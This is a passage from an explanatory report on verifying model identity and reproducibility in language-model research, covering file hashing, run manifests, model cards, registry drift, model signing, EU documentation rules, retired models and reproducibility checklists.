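| Host | The researchers' own cluster, with NVIDIA H200 GPUs | – |
| Date | July 2026 | The start and end time of each run |

This is a better record than most papers provide. The commit normally covers the tokenizer and template too, unless the program substitutes its own. The defaults are also worth recording because they can change results, as Ollama's hidden repetition penalty did.

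Five checks make the manifest useful:

1. Download the files by their full commit and compare their hashes with any that the developer has published. This exposes an altered mirror or a damaged download.
2. If the study uses several checkpoints, confirm that their hashes all differ, then compare each one with the same step of any sister model. The first comparison would have caught Pythia's cloned single files, and the second could have caught its copied shards.
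3. Tokenize the test sentence. The beginning token should appear once if the model expects one, and the end token should not be empty. This would have caught the faulty LLaMA settings before anyone trained on them.
4. Hash the finished prompts and confirm that they differ between conditions.
5. Hash the model files again when the run ends.

None of these checks would have corrected the label on text-davinci-002, because the error was in what people believed about its training.

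### The weights that changed during an experiment

A case from October 2026 shows why the fifth check is needed even for files on a researcher's own computer. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) compared small language models that explain security flaws in code, running them through Ollama on one machine.

When Ollama first loaded two of the models, it automatically converted them to a newer format and switched to new weight files. The first requests ran on the old files and the rest on the new ones. For one of the two models, the new file was byte-for-byte identical to the weights of the study's main model, so after the switch the researchers were comparing that model with itself.

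Their test program had recorded the hashes only at the start, so the original report listed files that had produced only the first few answers. Recording them again at the end would have revealed the switch, but not which answers came from which file. It would also have missed any change that was undone before the end.

Ghifiardi and Rachman now take a new record after each model's set of requests and treat the set as exploratory if anything has changed. They plan to record the hash before and after every request and exclude any run in which it changes. These checks need not be slow, because Ollama stores each file's hash and a program can look it up without recalculating it.

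They found a second gap when they audited their own published results. They had reported that 57% of the main model's explanations cited only evidence it had been shown, but they could not reproduce the figure. They had not kept the individual answers, and the code version they recorded at the end of the run did not exist when the run began.

### Model cards

A model card is a page where a developer describes a model's training, intended uses and limitations. An accurate card is the simplest protection against a misunderstanding like the one about text-davinci-002. OpenAI eventually cleared up that misunderstanding with a similar page.

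Most cards don't contain enough to do this. Ajibode and colleagues found that only 15.6% of repositories gave any information about training data, and 2% linked to its source. About 71% did not state how the publisher had modified the base model, for example by fine-tuning or quantizing it. Even a completed entry can be uninformative, as with one card that described its model as a fine-tuned version of BERT "on an unknown dataset".

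Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) studied 760,460 models in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*. They note that publishers mostly fill in model cards by hand, which can lead to errors and omissions. They also cite earlier research that found that less popular models tend to have less complete documentation. This is a particular problem for safety researchers, who often need obscure models, such as a copy of Llama that an individual has altered so that it no longer refuses requests.

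There is less evidence on how often the completed entries are wrong, because checking them requires an independent source. When *RECLAIM* found that a paper and a card disagreed, either could have been wrong. A card is therefore a reasonable place to learn what a publisher believes about a model, but if a paper's conclusion depends on how the model was trained, the researcher needs the training code, the data or a statement from someone who did the training.

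Automatically generated files are more complete. Ajibode and colleagues found that 98% of repositories had a configuration file identifying the base model, but these files seldom record how the publisher modified it.

### Registries and copies that fall behind

Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face are also called registries. Researchers could reconstruct many of the faults in LLaMA and Pythia copies because Hugging Face keeps commit histories. Few model names include version numbers, and these are much less informative than commit histories. Ajibode and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of changes in major versions, such as v2, and minor ones, such as v1.1, so a researcher can't assume that the changes from v1.0 to v1.1 are too small to matter.

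A registry copy can also fall behind the code that produced it. Developers often keep training code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face, with no automatic link between them. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2025) compared the two sites for 325 model families in *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models and their upstream*. Changes on GitHub took an average of 15.82 days to appear on Hugging Face. In the most common pattern, found in 39.4% of families, activity on the two sites barely overlapped, and often one site became inactive while work continued on the other.

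For example, the developer of an Indonesian version of BERT created its Hugging Face repository in June 2020 and did not update it until late September. During July and August, the developer corrected model names on GitHub, changed the base model in the code and added a training script. Only a few of these updates later reached Hugging Face.

The averages measure when activity took place on each site. They don't measure how many users downloaded a faulty model, and the study did not trace individual repairs from one site to the other. Still, the averages give researchers a reason to read both histories before starting an experiment, especially if the GitHub history lists a tokenizer or configuration fix.

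### Signed models

A published hash helps only if the user trusts the page it appears on. A digital signature connects the hash to an identity. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a standard format for this called OpenSSF Model Signing, and Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first full version of the accompanying software in April 2025. It works roughly as follows:

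1. The publisher's program hashes the model's files.
2. The publisher signs the result, using either a private key or a verified online identity such as a company email account.
3. The user's program hashes the downloaded files and checks that they match the signed record.
4. It also checks that the signature belongs to the publisher the user expected.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the online method records each signing in a public log, so anyone can verify a signature against it. IBM already signs some of its Granite models and tells users which IBM identity to look for. Users need to know this identity because anyone can sign a model, and a valid signature from an unknown account shows only that the account signed it.

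If Meta had signed the converted LLaMA files, users could have confirmed that a mirror was an exact copy, whoever hosted it. A mirror with a repaired tokenizer would have failed this check, as would one with damaged weights, because both differ from what Meta signed. Whoever repaired the tokenizer could have signed the new version, but that signature would have shown only who made the change, not whether it was correct.

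EleutherAI could likewise have signed the corrupted Pythia files, and they would have passed every check. A signature also applies only to stored files. In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that current signing covers neither a model's answers nor the origin of its training data. The proposal would extend signatures to both, but it is one person's draft, not a standard.

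*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes three methods that address what signatures miss: watermarks that developers build into the weights, tests that infer a model's ancestry, and "proof of training", which would let outsiders verify facts about how a developer trained a model. Proof of training comes closest to solving the text-davinci-002 problem. The paper presents all three as having unsolved problems, so researchers can't yet rely on them for routine checks.

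### The EU code of practice

Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) agree to keep documentation for each model. The standard form has a "Model authenticity" entry, which calls for evidence of the model's origin, such as a secure hash if the developer distributes files or a web address if the model is a hosted service.

This is much less useful to researchers than it sounds. The developer has to supply the evidence only "where available", and only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities when they request it. Companies that build products on the model don't receive it, and neither does the public, though the code encourages developers to consider publishing their documentation.

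A web address is also weak evidence, because it identifies where a service is, not which weights it runs. The documentation rules exempt models under free and open-source licences that meet the law's conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. Many of the models whose files outsiders could hash may therefore be exempt.

More promisingly, the form requires developers to list the models from which a new one was derived, with versions where several exist, and companies building on the model do receive that entry. Developers must also keep old versions of the documentation until 10 years after the model goes on the market. Those records could help an investigator with legal powers establish what a model name referred to in 2026. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

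### Safeguards for closed models

Users of closed models can't hash the weights, but they can start by requesting a dated snapshot. This reliably protects only against a moving alias. Kozłowski recommends recording the model name requested, the name the provider returns, the time and the endpoint. If the provider returns no exact name, the paper should be more cautious about attributing its results to a particular version, though the requested model may still have run.

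#### Saved outputs

Saving every raw answer is probably the most valuable safeguard for the effort it takes. It lets other people regrade the answers when a scoring system changes, as with Perspective. If each answer is dated, researchers can also exclude those from any period in which the provider later admits there was a fault. nostalgebraist could trace Jose's DeepSeek R1 requests to a single host only because Jose had published the logs.

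Ghifiardi and Rachman's experiments also show the benefit of keeping detailed records. In another run, a shorter prompt seemed to raise the share of well-grounded explanations from 56% to 72%. When they rechecked the records from that run, they found that the original scoring had left out 8 of the 80 explanations, which cited nothing. Counting those as failures reduced the 72% to 65%.

Storage is rarely an obstacle to keeping model outputs. Dong and colleagues describe a hypothetical study that makes 45,000 short requests to GPT-4o. At about 70 tokens per request and four characters per token, the text would take up about 13 megabytes. Privacy and the danger of publishing harmful answers are better reasons not to release outputs, but researchers can still keep them privately for an auditor.

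#### Known-answer tests and mixed conditions

In a known-answer test, a researcher sends the same prompts before and after an experiment and compares the replies. This would easily have detected the change in 2023 that stopped GPT-4 writing out its reasoning. Detecting smaller changes takes many more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 20%, a researcher needs about 200 prompts each time. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 11%, they need nearly 15,000 each time.

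These tests can also miss a fault that begins and ends during the experiment. Mixing the test prompts in with the ordinary requests reduces that risk.

Interleaving the experimental conditions in random order takes even less effort, and it protects against an update partway through a study just as it does against a changing mix of hosts. If an update raises refusals from 10% to 20% at the halfway point, running the whole baseline first creates a false 10-point effect, while random ordering gives about 15% in both conditions. Neither version of the model has a 15% refusal rate, so interleaving protects comparisons between conditions but not absolute rates. It also doesn't help when comparing new results with figures from an old paper.

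#### Retired models

Researchers can't use saved outputs to answer a new question about a model that no longer exists, and some models last only a short time. According to the retirement dates that Dong and colleagues collected, OpenAI withdrew the preview of GPT-4.5 less than five months after its release, and scheduled the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 for retirement on 11 December 2026. Access can also end suddenly, as when the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026.

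In 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes future replication possible in principle, but storing a model doesn't give outsiders a way to run it. Developers retire models partly because keeping each one available costs money.

Dong and colleagues argue that the research community should secure lasting access to models through open alternatives and public investment. One way would be for a public body or group of universities to run retired models as a shared service for approved researchers, under agreements with the developers. It could also publish a hash for each model, so that researchers would no longer rely only on the company selling a model for evidence of its identity.

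Developers would have good reasons to hesitate, since every extra organisation that holds the weights is another place someone could steal them from. The service would also need to preserve the original serving software, because the same weights can behave differently in a newer program. In a more modest version, the developer would keep the weights and reopen a retired model for a few weeks when enough researchers wanted to replicate work on it. That would be cheaper and more secure, but users would again have to trust the developer about which model was running.

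### What checklists ask for

Many conferences require authors to complete a reproducibility checklist. Dong and colleagues compared a new checklist of their own with four existing ones. These were GUIDE-LLM, a 2026 checklist for behavioural science, and the checklists of the ACL language-processing community and the AI conferences NeurIPS and AAAI.

| Item in the new checklist | GUIDE-LLM | ACL | NeurIPS | AAAI |
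|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model name and version | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Date of access | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hosting platform and type of access | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Checkpoint revision, precision and software | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Whether the provider plans to retire the model | No | No | No | No |
| How to replicate the work after retirement | No | No | No | No |

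Dong and colleagues made these judgments themselves, and any list will look incomplete when its critics choose the items. Still, three of the four lists don't require a date, which is a serious gap because readers need the date to connect a paper with a known serving bug.

To prepare for a model's retirement, authors can release their raw outputs, name an open model that gives a comparable baseline, or state that exact replication will be impossible. The last option warns readers not to plan a replication that can't happen, though it may look like an excuse. The new checklist also has gaps. It includes the checkpoint revision but no file hashes, and it has no separate entry for the tokenizer or chat template, so an author could complete it in full and still have trained with LLaMA's empty end token.

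### The objections, and a minimum set

The objection that the checklist takes too much work is easier to sympathize with. Authors fill in the new checklist once for each use of a model, with eight entries for a model they run themselves and ten for a hosted one. Papers that use open models test a median of three, which would require 24 entries, and a comparison of 20 hosted models would require 200. Dong and colleagues warn that checklists must not become a burden on researchers with few resources. They want reviewers to use the answers as information, not as grounds for rejecting a paper.

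The other objection, which has good evidence behind it, is that people will tick the boxes without checking anything. Reproducibility badges did not rule out versioning problems in Siddiq and colleagues' sample. In the benchmark that Kozłowski audited, an honest author could have listed prompts A and B on any form because the plan named them. The same project's log recorded two empty files as successful, and its public archive still contained old model names after the manuscript was corrected.

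Both objections apply mainly to records that people write from memory. A program can write most of a manifest while the experiment runs, which takes little effort and records what happened instead of what the author intended. Gemma 4's weights take up about 62 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, so a computer that hashes one gigabyte a second would hash them in about a minute.

Researchers who run a model themselves should at least record the full commit, the hashes of the loaded files at the start and end of each run, the software versions, and one complete prompt as token IDs. If they use several checkpoints, they should also compare the hashes with one another. Researchers who use a hosted model should at least use a dated snapshot where one exists, run the conditions in random order, and record the host, the raw outputs, and the returned model name and time of each answer.

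Signatures are worth checking when a developer provides them, but few researchers can make a developer provide them. Known-answer tests are worth adding when a study runs for weeks or reports an absolute rate. In Dong and colleagues' GPT-4o example, 45,000 requests cost $11.25, so 200 extra prompts before the study and 200 after would cost about 10 cents.
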